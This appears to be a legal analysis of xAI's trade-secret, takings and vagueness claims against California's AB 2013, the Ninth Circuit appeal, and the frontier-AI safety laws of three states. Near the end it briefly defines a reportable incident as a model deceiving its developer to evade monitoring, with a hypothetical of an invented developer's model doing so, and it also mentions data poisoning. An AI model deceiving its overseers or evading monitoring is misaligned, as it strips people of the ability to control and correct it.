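xAI could lose its free-speech claim and still win on property. Even if California may make the company describe its training data, the state may have to pay for any secrets that the description destroys. For this claim, xAI has to show that the information is a trade secret and that forcing the company to publish it amounts to taking it.

### How information becomes a trade secret

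Under both California and federal law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A trade secret needs no registration, unlike a patent, and loses protection once the information is public. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) explains that AI companies depend on this protection because copyright and patents cover few of the things that improve a model, such as skill in choosing data.

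In its injunction motion, xAI claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods for cleaning them. It has good evidence that it tries to protect this information. Employees sign confidentiality agreements, can open only the datasets they need, and lose access when a project no longer requires it.

CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming ownership of material it obtained from other people. That doesn't defeat the claim, because a new combination of public sources can be a trade secret even if anyone could visit each source. The level of detail required is a bigger problem for xAI. Hattingh (2026) notes in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that specific instructions, such as a recipe, qualify more easily than general facts. A developer with a secret filter that makes its model better at chemistry can say that it filters its data without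 revealing how.

### *Monsanto* and reasonable expectations

The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Takings Clause can protect trade secrets. Companies that wanted to sell a pesticide had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) research on the pesticide's safety. The agency could use one company's research to assess a rival's product and could publish some of the research. Monsanto argued that this took its property.

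The Court applied three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), a dispute over building above a railway station:

- the economic harm to the owner;
- the character of the government's action, such as how closely it resembles a seizure;
- the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, meaning what it could fairly count on when it spent the money.

The third factor decided the case, and the result depended on when Monsanto had submitted its research.

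| Research submitted | Legal protection at the time | Would use or publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | An explicit promise to protect research that the company marked as a trade secret | Yes, unless the company received adequate compensation |
| After September 1978 | Notice that the EPA could use the research and publish some of it | No |

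xAI can't point to a promise like the one Monsanto had from 1972 to 1978. It relies on general trade-secret statutes, which mainly let companies sue people who steal or misuse their secrets. Those statutes don't promise that a state will never require disclosure.

But Monsanto gave its research to the government to get a license, while xAI needs no license to offer Grok. California can argue, as Hattingh explains, that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state. PhRMA's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* in the Oregon drug-price case offers a counterargument from *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers in which the Supreme Court said that selling lawful products is not a "special governmental benefit" for which owners must give up their constitutional rights.

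#### Models released before AB 2013 became law

xAI's expectations argument is strongest for its older models. The company began developing them in March and April 2023. A legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, and the governor signed it that September. By then xAI had already released Grok-1 and Grok-2, but the law covers them because it applies to models released since the start of 2022. When xAI chose the data for Grok-1, it had no notice that it would have to describe it. Sokhansanj thinks this could strengthen the takings claim, and Hattingh adds that a developer can't now go back and decide not to release an old model.

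xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 in July 2025, after AB 2013 had become law. The company could argue that these models still use sources it found in 2023, so describing those sources would expose secrets that predate the law. It would need evidence about particular datasets to show that.

xAI had no promise of secrecy even for the early models, so its position looks more like Monsanto's before October 1972 than during the years when Monsanto had protection.

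#### Is destroying secrecy a taking in itself?

xAI's more ambitious theory would avoid the three factors altogether. Some government actions are takings regardless of their purpose or how little harm they do, and lawyers call these "per se" takings. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a California regulation that let union organizers onto farms. xAI argues that a trade secret consists almost entirely of the right to keep others out, so publication destroys the whole property.

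Hattingh points out that the state wouldn't gain control of anything, since a secret stops existing when everyone knows it. xAI replies by citing *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), in which the Supreme Court found a taking after the government made suppliers' legal claims on unfinished boats worthless.

Few courts have considered the theory. The closest precedent is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that could have exposed cigarette ingredients. Musser notes that the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought publication would destroy the property completely, while the other relied on the *Penn Central* factors.

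The panel hearing xAI's appeal probably can't adopt the theory. xAI complained in its Supreme Court brief that the Ninth Circuit refused in the Oregon case to extend the rule to intangible property such as trade secrets. The company therefore needs the Supreme Court to change the law, and it has also reserved the right to ask the justices to overrule *Penn Central*.

### Are AI developers in a "highly regulated" industry?

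An Oregon agency can publish drugmakers' trade secrets when the public interest requires it. According to PhRMA, the Ninth Circuit accepted that publication destroys a trade secret but still found no taking. The court held that drugmakers can't reasonably expect secrecy because they choose to operate in a "highly regulated" industry.

California used similar reasoning against xAI. In a passage xAI quotes in its Supreme Court brief, the state argued that although "generative AI is novel", the company "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny".

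The Oregon decision doesn't fit AI developers well. Governments have regulated drugmakers for generations, and drugmakers generally need federal approval before they can sell a new drug, but in 2023 a company could release a chatbot without prior approval. If a company can lose protection for its trade secrets because it should have expected some regulation eventually, almost any new industry could lose that protection.

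Hattingh argues instead that xAI couldn't reasonably assume such a new field would stay unregulated. California already requires disclosures about the chemicals in cleaning products, cookware and pesticides. These are fair points about regulation in general, but they don't show that xAI should have expected to have to publish details of its datasets. xAI can also distinguish the Oregon law because the agency there considers whether the public interest requires disclosure, while AB 2013 has no procedure for requesting confidentiality.

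xAI's attack on the Oregon decision itself is less convincing. It says that pesticide companies were highly regulated too, yet *Monsanto* protected their expectations. But the Court protected them only for the years when they had an explicit promise. For the years before that, the Court thought heavy regulation made disclosure a foreseeable risk.

PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to review both the takings ruling and the speech ruling. Scherer (2026), in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*, notes that the case could affect compelled disclosure across regulated sectors. A win for PhRMA on the takings issue would remove one of California's defenses, but xAI would still have to prove that it has a trade secret to lose.

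### Why Judge Bernal found the claim too general

Judge Bernal rejected the trade-secret claim because xAI hadn't shown that AB 2013 would expose a trade secret. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, quote him acknowledging that, "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets". But he concluded that xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading" prevented him from ruling in its favor.

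According to PPC Land, xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, but argued that the differences matter. xAI didn't say in the complaint that its own datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than competitors', or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

The motion has the same weakness. It explains that some developers of legal models may use obvious sources, such as court websites, while others find useful material on Justia, a free legal website, or at the Government Publishing Office. It doesn't say whether xAI uses either one.

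xAI replies that even a partial list of sources would guide its rivals. They would compare the list with their own data and immediately try to acquire whatever they lacked. The size of a dataset could show them how large the gap was, and the cleaning methods could suggest which data xAI considers most useful. This is plausible, but any AI company could say the same. California can answer that xAI has identified no specific secret, so a court has no way to tell whether a summary would reveal one. xAI doesn't have to publish the secret to identify it, because courts can accept such evidence under seal.

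The company has a better argument about timing. In *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that federal trade-secret law doesn't require a plaintiff to identify its secrets in detail before the parties exchange evidence. That should help xAI avoid dismissal of the claim in Judge Bernal's court. It doesn't help much with an injunction, because to get one xAI must show now that it will probably win.

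xAI also notes that judges in copyright lawsuits against AI companies have restricted access to information about training data. Those orders show that the information can be sensitive, but they often cover much more detailed material than a high-level summary, including the data itself.

#### The summaries already online

xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all posted summaries. Sokhansanj argues that xAI would therefore probably have to show that compliance would harm it in a way that it didn't harm its competitors. xAI says its own summary reveals no trade secrets, so its claim depends on California demanding more.

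PPC Land reports that California declined to rule out enforcing the law against xAI, which helped persuade Judge Bernal that the threat was real enough for the company to sue. The existing summaries prove that developers can write something harmless, but not that this is enough to comply.

xAI's European summaries may cause it more trouble. Having published a size range and several kinds of sources for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, the company can't claim that those facts are still secret. It published them after Judge Bernal's ruling, so they weren't in the record he considered, but California could use them if the case returns to him.

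### The vagueness claim

A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person can't tell what it requires, or if officials have so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts demand more clarity from laws that affect speech and less from business regulations that carry only civil penalties, and AB 2013 fits both descriptions.

The Volokh Conspiracy reprints Judge Bernal's responses to xAI's main objections.

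| Wording | xAI's objection | Judge Bernal's response |
|---|---|---|
| "High-level summary" | It could mean 100 words or 100 pages | The phrase may be unclear alone, but a precise list of topics follows it |
| "Dataset" and "data point" | A dataset could be one collection from a website or all public information on the internet | xAI uses "dataset" easily in its own complaint and hasn't alleged that the industry finds the terms ambiguous |
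| "Including, but not limited to" | A developer can't know what else to disclose | A law can be clear enough without any list of factors, so an incomplete list is probably sufficient |
| "Training" and "development" | Developers may use many more datasets in development than in training | The answer requires evidence about the legislature's intent and the industry's usage |

His response on "dataset" doesn't fully answer xAI's objection. People use the word "book" without difficulty but may still disagree about whether a three-volume novel is one book or three. xAI has a similar problem in counting its datasets, though it can avoid most of the difficulty by stating how it counted.

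The open-ended list is harder to defend. A list of factors usually guides a decision, but this one determines what a company must publish, and the company may face a penalty if it leaves something out. California could largely solve the problem by confirming that addressing the twelve listed items is enough.

xAI's best point is the difference between training and development. Suppose it bought a dataset, ran a few experiments and decided not to train Grok on it. The company arguably used the dataset "in the development" of Grok, but the data had no part in training the final model.

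Judge Bernal also wrote that xAI was bringing only an as-applied challenge, although xAI argued in its motion that the law is vague "both facially and as applied". xAI could ask the Ninth Circuit to consider the broader facial claim, but that claim would be difficult to win because many of the law's requirements are clear, such as disclosing whether a developer bought its data or used synthetic data.

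The vagueness and takings claims are also in tension. If AB 2013 clearly requires detailed information, xAI's takings claim is stronger but its vagueness claim is weaker. The panel could reject both by reading "high-level summary" to mean a general description, but California's courts wouldn't have to follow that reading because they have the final word on what a state law means.

### Four versions of one disclosure

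The secrecy claim depends heavily on how much detail the law requires. Suppose Harbor Letters, the invented service for tenants, adds legal material to the training data for its next model. It collects court decisions from public websites and buys copies of legal briefs from three invented data vendors. The company could describe these sources in four ways.

| Version | Disclosure | What a tenant learns | What a rival learns | Secrecy claim |
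|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Public web data and data from third parties" | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Very weak |
| B | "Court decisions from public websites and eviction briefs bought from commercial vendors" | The model has seen material relevant to eviction | Eviction briefs may be worth buying | Weak |
| C | "Court decisions from Justia and the Government Publishing Office, and eviction briefs bought from three commercial vendors" | Where the decisions came from, which helps in checking for gaps | Which websites to copy | Possible, if rivals have overlooked those websites |
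| D | Version C, with the names of the vendors: Alder Data, Brook Records and Cedar Briefs | A little more, mainly if a vendor has a bad reputation | Whom to call to buy the same briefs | Strongest, if the vendors are not already well known |

Version A is uninformative because it could describe almost any chatbot. Tenants gain the most from the change from A to B, and the company reveals very little by making it. The change from C to D helps rivals much more than it helps most tenants.

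Even version D doesn't automatically reveal a trade secret. If every legal AI company already buys from Alder Data, keeping its name secret has little value. The claim is also weaker if Alder has agreed to sell only to Harbor Letters, since rivals who learned its name couldn't buy the same data. xAI's prediction that competitors would rush to acquire its sources is most plausible when a source is for sale and competitors have overlooked it.

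Naming websites can create a security risk too. Musser explains that people who know how a developer collects its data can plant manipulated material in it, which is called data poisoning. Hattingh cites the same danger as a reason for disclosure, because outsiders who know a model's sources can assess how exposed it is. A developer can address part of this concern by describing the kinds of websites it uses and saying that it checks for manipulation.

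Version B gives California the best chance of defending AB 2013 against both free-speech and takings claims. However, item 1 requires "the sources or owners of the datasets", which could mean naming them. If the state insisted on version D, xAI's takings claim would become much more serious.

### What a developer would have to prove

To win a takings claim, a developer would need evidence about its own data:

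- a specific secret, such as a named source, an exact mixture of data or a cleaning method, which it could show to the judge under seal;
- testimony that competitors don't use the same source or method and couldn't easily discover it;
- tests comparing the model's performance with and without the data, or contracts showing what the data cost;
- records showing that it acquired the data before it could have known about AB 2013;
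- proof that California requires it to disclose the secret, such as a letter from the attorney general rejecting a more general summary.

Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial in a private dispute because the jury was wrongly told that the accused company had to prove the claimed secrets could have been discovered lawfully. A developer will therefore probably have to prove that its competitors couldn't readily obtain the information, which may take considerable work.

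The attorney general's letter could be the most important evidence. Without it, a court can assume that version B is enough and that the developer will lose nothing valuable.

Even a developer that proves a taking may not get an injunction. The Takings Clause allows the government to take property if it pays, and the Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts generally shouldn't block a taking when the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. California's constitution allows such lawsuits.

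xAI objects that AB 2013 itself provides no way to get paid. It cites a 2023 decision by the federal appeals court in St. Louis, which let drugmakers seek an order against a Minnesota law that made them give away insulin. The court reasoned that the companies would otherwise have to sue for compensation again and again. That fits xAI's case less well, because a company can lose a particular secret only once.

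### Why these claims would spread less far than a First Amendment win

A takings win would depend heavily on the developer's own trade secrets, so a competitor that uses widely available datasets couldn't rely on xAI's evidence about a rare dataset. A First Amendment win could protect companies from having to publish even facts that were never secret.

States could also fix these problems without giving up disclosure. They could let developers redact trade secrets, as SB 53 does, or apply a new law only to future models. Musser suggests letting companies claim compensation through arbitration, as in the system the Supreme Court accepted in *Monsanto*. California could address vagueness by defining "dataset" or publishing a template. Those changes wouldn't help if the First Amendment prevented the state from requiring the summary at all.

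A Supreme Court ruling that publishing a trade secret is always a taking would have much wider effects, because it would apply to every industry with trade secrets. Most current AI transparency proposals would require information too general to raise the issue, according to Musser, but more detailed requirements could face serious takings challenges even if xAI loses this appeal.

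## How to read the ruling and whom it binds

The Ninth Circuit had not ruled on xAI's appeal by late November 2026, and it has no deadline. Anyone else who has to follow or write a disclosure law will need to know the court's reasons and the scope of any injunction, as well as whether xAI won.

### Six possible rulings

The panel affirms if it leaves Judge Bernal's denial of the injunction in place, and it reverses if it decides he should have granted one. It can also set aside his order and have him reconsider the request.

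| What the panel does | xAI | Other developers | Other disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms under *Zauderer* | Must keep publishing. Its speech claim is probably finished unless a higher court steps in | Must keep publishing, with little reason to sue over speech | States in the Ninth Circuit can defend factual product disclosures under the lenient test |
| Affirms under *Central Hudson* | Must keep publishing, but can still try to prove that the law demands too much | Must keep publishing. One with better evidence could bring its own case | States can win, but they have to justify the fit between each law and its purpose |
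| Affirms because xAI's record is thin | Must keep publishing, but can return with specific evidence | Must keep publishing, and learn what evidence a challenge needs | Little changes |
| Sends the case back for a different test | Gets another round before Judge Bernal, with the law in force unless a court suspends it | Must keep publishing | The test the panel names will govern similar laws in nine states |
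| Reverses for some of the twelve items | Can leave out the blocked items for now | Still owe all twelve | Laws that ask for the same kind of information become easier to attack |
| Reverses under strict scrutiny | Is safe from the attorney general while the lawsuit continues | Still owe a summary, but have a strong basis for their own lawsuits | Laws that make companies address the public are at serious risk in nine states |

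The appeal could realistically end in a split result, as the climate-disclosure case did. The Ninth Circuit also reached a split result in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), about a California law on social media addiction. The judges denied the trade group NetChoice nearly everything it asked for on appeal, but sided with it on one point and told the trial judge to modify his injunction.

### Forecasts

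The named experts who made predictions before the hearing expected xAI to struggle. Ben Rashkovich, one of the two lawyers on Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), told Transformer that the courts would probably lean toward California. The brief, which gives his reasons, calls the legal issues "clear and well-established" and argues that courts have consistently upheld such laws under *Zauderer*. "Consistently" is too strong, because the Ninth Circuit has blocked several required disclosures in recent years, including the reports in *X Corp.* and the cancer warning for glyphosate.

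Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation also thought xAI would probably lose, but he compared the lawsuit to an existential risk because a win, though unlikely, would have enormous consequences.

Sokhansanj wrote in January that xAI's claims faced "significant hurdles", partly because its competitors had already posted summaries. On the free-speech claim, he thought xAI was asking judges to narrow the states' existing powers, an argument better suited to appeals courts or the Supreme Court than to a trial judge. He also noted that the Supreme Court had recently declined to revisit its disclosure rules in a dispute over graphic cigarette warnings.

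Events since January have helped both sides. Judge Bernal ruled against xAI, and the climate-disclosure ruling took a broad view of commercial speech. But the Supreme Court has asked for the Solicitor General's views on the Oregon drug-price case, so the justices may be more willing to reconsider disclosure rules than they were a year ago. None of these forecasts covers which test the panel will choose.

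### Published or unpublished

The top of the first page shows whether a Ninth Circuit ruling is binding precedent. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is binding because it is marked "FOR PUBLICATION." The court decides most of its appeals in unpublished memoranda, which are usually short and unsigned. A memorandum settles the dispute between the parties, and lawyers can cite it in later cases, but no other judge has to follow it.

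The court's rules favor publication when a decision clarifies the law or involves a question of substantial public importance. The decision in this appeal seems to qualify, since it will be one of the first appellate rulings on AI transparency requirements, according to Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). But a panel that affirmed only because xAI's evidence was too general could do so in a short unpublished memorandum. The First Amendment question would then remain open even in California, because one trial judge's order doesn't bind another. Anyone who thinks the memorandum should be published would have 60 days to ask the court to publish it.

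#### Where a published opinion binds

If the Ninth Circuit panel publishes its opinion, federal trial judges in Alaska, Arizona, California, Hawaii, Idaho, Montana, Nevada, Oregon, Washington, Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands would have to follow its interpretation of the Constitution. The opinion would not cancel another state's law, which somebody would still have to challenge in court. Tech Jack Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* (2026) therefore overstates the effect when it predicts that a win for xAI could undo training-data requirements in several states at once.

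New York, Illinois and Colorado belong to the Second, Seventh and Tenth Circuits. Judges there may find the opinion persuasive, but they have to start from their own circuit's precedents. A judge in New York would have to consider *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), in which the Second Circuit used the lenient test to uphold Vermont's labeling requirement for lamps containing mercury. A judge in Illinois would have to consider a 2006 decision in which the Seventh Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a required "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, because the label conveyed an opinion. If the circuits disagreed about AI disclosures, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take a case on the question.

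State judges don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit on the federal Constitution either, even in California. The attorney general would probably enforce AB 2013 in state court, under the Unfair Competition Law. A developer could cite a Ninth Circuit victory for xAI in its defense, but the judge would be free to disagree. The developer generally couldn't move the case to federal court just because its defense relies on the First Amendment. Federal judges also tend not to interfere once a state enforcement case has begun. A developer that wants a judge who must follow the Ninth Circuit would do better to sue first in federal court, as xAI did.

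### Which claim decided it

The panel can reverse if it accepts any one of xAI's claims, but to affirm it has to reject every claim that xAI pressed on appeal. California might therefore lose without the panel deciding the free speech question. If the panel found only that AB 2013 is too vague, for example, the legislature could clarify it.

The panel would also have to consider the other conditions for an injunction, such as irreparable harm. In its motion, xAI argued that a likely constitutional violation almost automatically satisfies these conditions. It said any loss of constitutional rights is irreparable "no matter how brief the violation", and the public has no interest in enforcing an unconstitutional law. Ninth Circuit precedent largely supports this argument in speech cases. If the panel agrees with xAI on the First Amendment, it will probably order an injunction without asking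 Judge Bernal to weigh the harms first.

### Which test the panel used

A California victory under *Central Hudson* would leave future challengers more arguments than a victory under *Zauderer* would. Suppose Oregon required developers to publish how much electricity they used to train each model. Under *Zauderer*, the state would have to show that the figure was factual and reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as informing buyers. A developer challenging the law would then have to argue mostly about the burden of complying.

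Under *Central Hudson*, Oregon would have to show that publishing the figures directly advanced its purpose. A developer could call an expert to testify that buyers ignore electricity use, and argue that one annual total for the company would be enough. Oregon might still win, as California did on Scope 1 and 2 emissions. But the case would take longer and cost more, and a judge might suspend the law in the meantime. Rashkovich worries about AI laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably" as companies repeatedly seek preliminary injunctions.

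Knowing which test the panel applied isn't enough, though, because judges can apply *Central Hudson* strictly or leniently. If the panel accepted common sense in place of studies, states would have less to fear from the test. A law that survived the harder test would also be a useful model for other legislatures.

The ruling's effect on later cases also depends on its exact wording. If the panel concludes that *Central Hudson* governs AB 2013, later panels will have to follow that conclusion for similar laws. If it concludes that the law is probably valid "even under" *Central Hudson*, it leaves open which test applies, and states can continue to argue for *Zauderer*. At least two of the three judges must also agree on the reasoning. If two judges vote for the same result for different reasons, neither judge's reasoning might bind later panels.

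### What evidence was missing

The panel may blame either side for the gaps Judge Bernal found in the record. If it blames xAI, the next challenger will know to bring specific evidence about its own data. If it blames California, states should collect evidence before they legislate, for example by asking hospitals and law firms that buy AI systems which facts they use.

xAI might also have tried a lower standard. The Ninth Circuit sometimes grants a preliminary injunction to a challenger that raises only "serious questions" about a law, if the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favor. Judge Bernal's finding of a "distinct possibility" that xAI would prevail might satisfy the first half of that standard. But xAI didn't rely on it in its January motion, and appeals judges seldom grant relief on an argument that a party didn't make in the trial court.

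### Whom an injunction would protect

xAI's motion asks for an order that stops Attorney General Bonta from enforcing AB 2013, without limiting the request to xAI. The first page even describes the case as an "action seeking statewide relief". The company is unlikely to get an order that broad because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025).

That case arose from President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, which several trial judges had blocked nationwide. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal judges probably have no power to issue universal injunctions, meaning orders that protect people who haven't sued. A judge can give complete relief to the plaintiffs, but no more. Because the reasoning concerns the powers of federal courts, it limits injunctions against state laws as well as federal policies.

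Complete relief for a plaintiff sometimes also helps people who didn't sue. If a judge orders someone to turn down loud music, all the neighbors benefit, even if only one of them sued. AB 2013 is different because California can exempt xAI from the law and still enforce it against OpenAI.

This limit is separate from the as-applied nature of xAI's speech and takings claims. Whether a challenge is facial or as-applied determines how much of the law is unconstitutional under the court's reasoning, while *CASA* determines whom the order protects. Even if xAI won its facial vagueness claim, the injunction would probably protect only xAI. California might then stop enforcing the law altogether, but it wouldn't have to.

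#### What other developers would still owe

Harbor Letters, the invented service for tenants, would still have to post its summary before releasing its new model in January, even if the panel ruled for xAI the day before the release. If it sued, it could rely on the opinion, but it would have no injunction until a judge granted one.

Developers could also sue as a group, since *CASA* left class actions available and a trade association can seek relief on behalf of its members. But Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025) warns that technology associations may have trouble establishing their right to sue for members. In that case, the Ninth Circuit wouldn't let NetChoice bring an as-applied challenge to limits on personalized feeds, because the challenge depended on how each member's algorithm worked. An association challenging AB 2013 would face the same objection if its claims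 depended on each member's datasets.

#### Limits on xAI's own protection

The order xAI wants would cover Attorney General Bonta and his employees, agents and successors. The local prosecutors and private individuals who can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law are not defendants. The attorney general supervises California's district attorneys, so xAI could argue that the order covers them too, but that isn't certain.

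A preliminary injunction might not protect xAI permanently. The Supreme Court has never settled whether a state that eventually wins can seek penalties for violations committed while an injunction was in force. Even with an injunction, xAI would be wise to keep the records it would need to write a full summary later.

### After the ruling

The table gives the usual time limits, with dates for an imaginary ruling on 15 January 2027.

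| Step | Time limit | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Either side asks for rehearing, by the panel or en banc | 14 days after the judgment | 29 January |
| The Ninth Circuit issues its mandate, if nobody has asked for rehearing | 7 days after the period for asking ends | 5 February |
| The losing side asks the Supreme Court for review | 90 days after the judgment | 15 April |
| The same step, with the longest extension | Up to 60 more days | 14 June |

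The mandate is the formal order that returns the case to Judge Bernal and makes the ruling take effect between the parties. A timely request for rehearing delays the mandate until seven days after the court denies the request, and the 90-day deadline to petition the Supreme Court runs from that denial. The losing side can also ask the Ninth Circuit to hold the mandate while it seeks Supreme Court review, but it must show that its petition raises a substantial question and that there is good cause to wait.

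If California wins, nothing changes for developers when the mandate issues, because the law is already in force. If xAI wins, Judge Bernal would normally enter the injunction only after receiving the mandate, so California could enforce AB 2013 against xAI for at least another three weeks. The panel could avoid this by issuing the mandate immediately or by granting temporary protection itself, as the court did against SB 261 in the climate case.

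Rehearing en banc requires a majority vote of the court's active judges, and most requests fail. The losing side can petition the Supreme Court without first seeking rehearing.

#### Back before Judge Bernal

Unless the parties settle, the lawsuit then continues in the trial court. xAI's complaint asks for a declaration that AB 2013 is unconstitutional and a permanent injunction against enforcing it, according to Goodwin (2026). The two sides would exchange evidence, and Judge Bernal could decide the case on the documents or hold a trial. The panel's conclusions about the law would bind him, but its prediction of who will win would not. The losing side could appeal again.

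Litigation over an injunction can take years. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit set aside most of an injunction against California's children's online safety law. Legal Newsline reports that NetChoice went back to the trial judge, who blocked the whole law again in March 2025 and added an alternative order covering seven provisions. California appealed again, and the Ninth Circuit issued its second opinion in March 2026, 19 months after the first.

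*X Corp.* ended much sooner. California settled in February 2025, five months after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, and agreed not to enforce the reporting requirements that the court had found probably unconstitutional.

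## Testing other state AI laws against the ruling

A state AI law usually imposes many separate duties, and a ruling for xAI would threaten some of them much more than others. The climate-disclosure ruling split a single statute this way, allowing two kinds of emissions report and rejecting a third. A lawyer has to assess each provision of another AI law separately to determine whether it is at risk.

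### Six questions to ask about each provision

| Question | Answer that helps the state | Answer that helps a challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Does the duty require speech or conduct? | The company must do something, such as run a test | The company must publish something |
| Does it seek facts or judgments? | A number, a date or a past event | A prediction, an opinion or a reason |
| Who is the audience? | An agency that regulates the company | The public, on the company's own website |
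| Does it concern a product on sale? | It describes a product that customers can use now | It describes the company's views or other people's conduct |
| Can the company redact secrets? | Yes | No |
| What interest does the state claim? | Preventing a specific harm, with evidence | Curiosity, or transparency for its own sake |

The first question can end the analysis, because the First Amendment rarely protects a company from having to act. Some duties to act also affect speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court gave the example of a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which is still a rule about hiring even though it forces an employer to take down a sign saying "White Applicants Only". A duty to publish test results is different, because its whole purpose is publication.

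The questions about facts, audience and product mostly determine which free-speech test applies. The judge then considers the state's interest when deciding whether the law passes that test. Redaction matters most for takings claims, though it also makes a speech requirement less burdensome.

Courts can block a disclosure requirement under the First Amendment even when it covers only numbers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* lists what platforms had to report under the law in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, including statistics on the posts they had flagged in categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit also blocked the requirement to report those statistics. To count hate speech, a platform must first decide what qualifies as hate speech. In December 2024, a federal trial judge in California also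 blocked a duty to disclose usage figures under the state's social media addiction law. The Oregon drug-price decision and the climate-disclosure ruling have since made requirements to report such figures easier to defend.

Requiring companies to report to an agency doesn't fully protect a law either. California's children's online safety law required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to give the attorney general those assessments on request. The assessments would have stayed confidential, but in August 2024 the Ninth Circuit still found the requirement probably unconstitutional because companies had to give opinions about which content was harmful. The court also suggested that a state might be able to require businesses to measure other risks of their services and report them to the government, which is very useful to states defending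 AI safety laws.

### The three frontier-model laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as sharing a "core regulatory template". If a challenge to a provision succeeds in one state, challengers could therefore reuse most of the argument in the other two, although judges in New York and Illinois don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

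The definitions of a frontier model are almost identical in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. Each covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing 500 trillion operations a second, would take about 230 days to reach that threshold.

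A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. xAI almost certainly qualifies because SpaceX's revenue counts. Harbor Letters, the invented service for tenants, is far too small. Fine-tuning someone else's frontier model also wouldn't make it a frontier developer in California or New York, where the definition depends on how much computing power the company itself uses. Illinois' wording is less explicit but probably means the same.

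The table shows the main duties. New York's governor signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois penalties and start dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California (SB 53, as enacted) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
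|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Published safety framework (large developers) | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| Changes to the framework | Publish within 30 days, with a justification | Same | Same |
| Published report on each new model | Seven basic items; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
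| Risks from internal use (large developers) | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Incident that poses an imminent danger to life | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Redaction | For trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance | Same | Same |
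| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Main addition to the template | None | Ownership statement and a share of the regulator's costs | Yearly independent audit |

Each state's attorney general enforces its law. The penalties in California and New York apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports and report incidents.

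Illinois' SB 315 seems to require model reports from January 2027, since it sets no later date for them. But a large developer's report must summarize risk assessments conducted under its safety framework, and Illinois doesn't require that framework until 2028. Most companies can avoid this problem by using the framework they already publish for California.

#### Duties to act and confidential reports

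SB 53 requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks as well as publish them, and it prohibits retaliation against employees who report serious dangers. A ruling for xAI on free-speech grounds would hardly affect these duties. It would not affect Illinois' requirement to hire an auditor either, though it might affect the requirement to publish the audit.

The incident reports are also fairly safe. The three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way:

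- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

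Suppose Larkfield, an invented large developer, discovers at noon on 1 March 2027 that a model has deceived its monitors in this way. It must report the incident to New York and Illinois by noon on 4 March, and to California by 16 March. Each state requires the date and a short, plain description, both factual. Larkfield must also explain why the incident qualifies, which takes some judgment. But the report goes to a government body that may need to respond, and the public can't obtain it through a records request.

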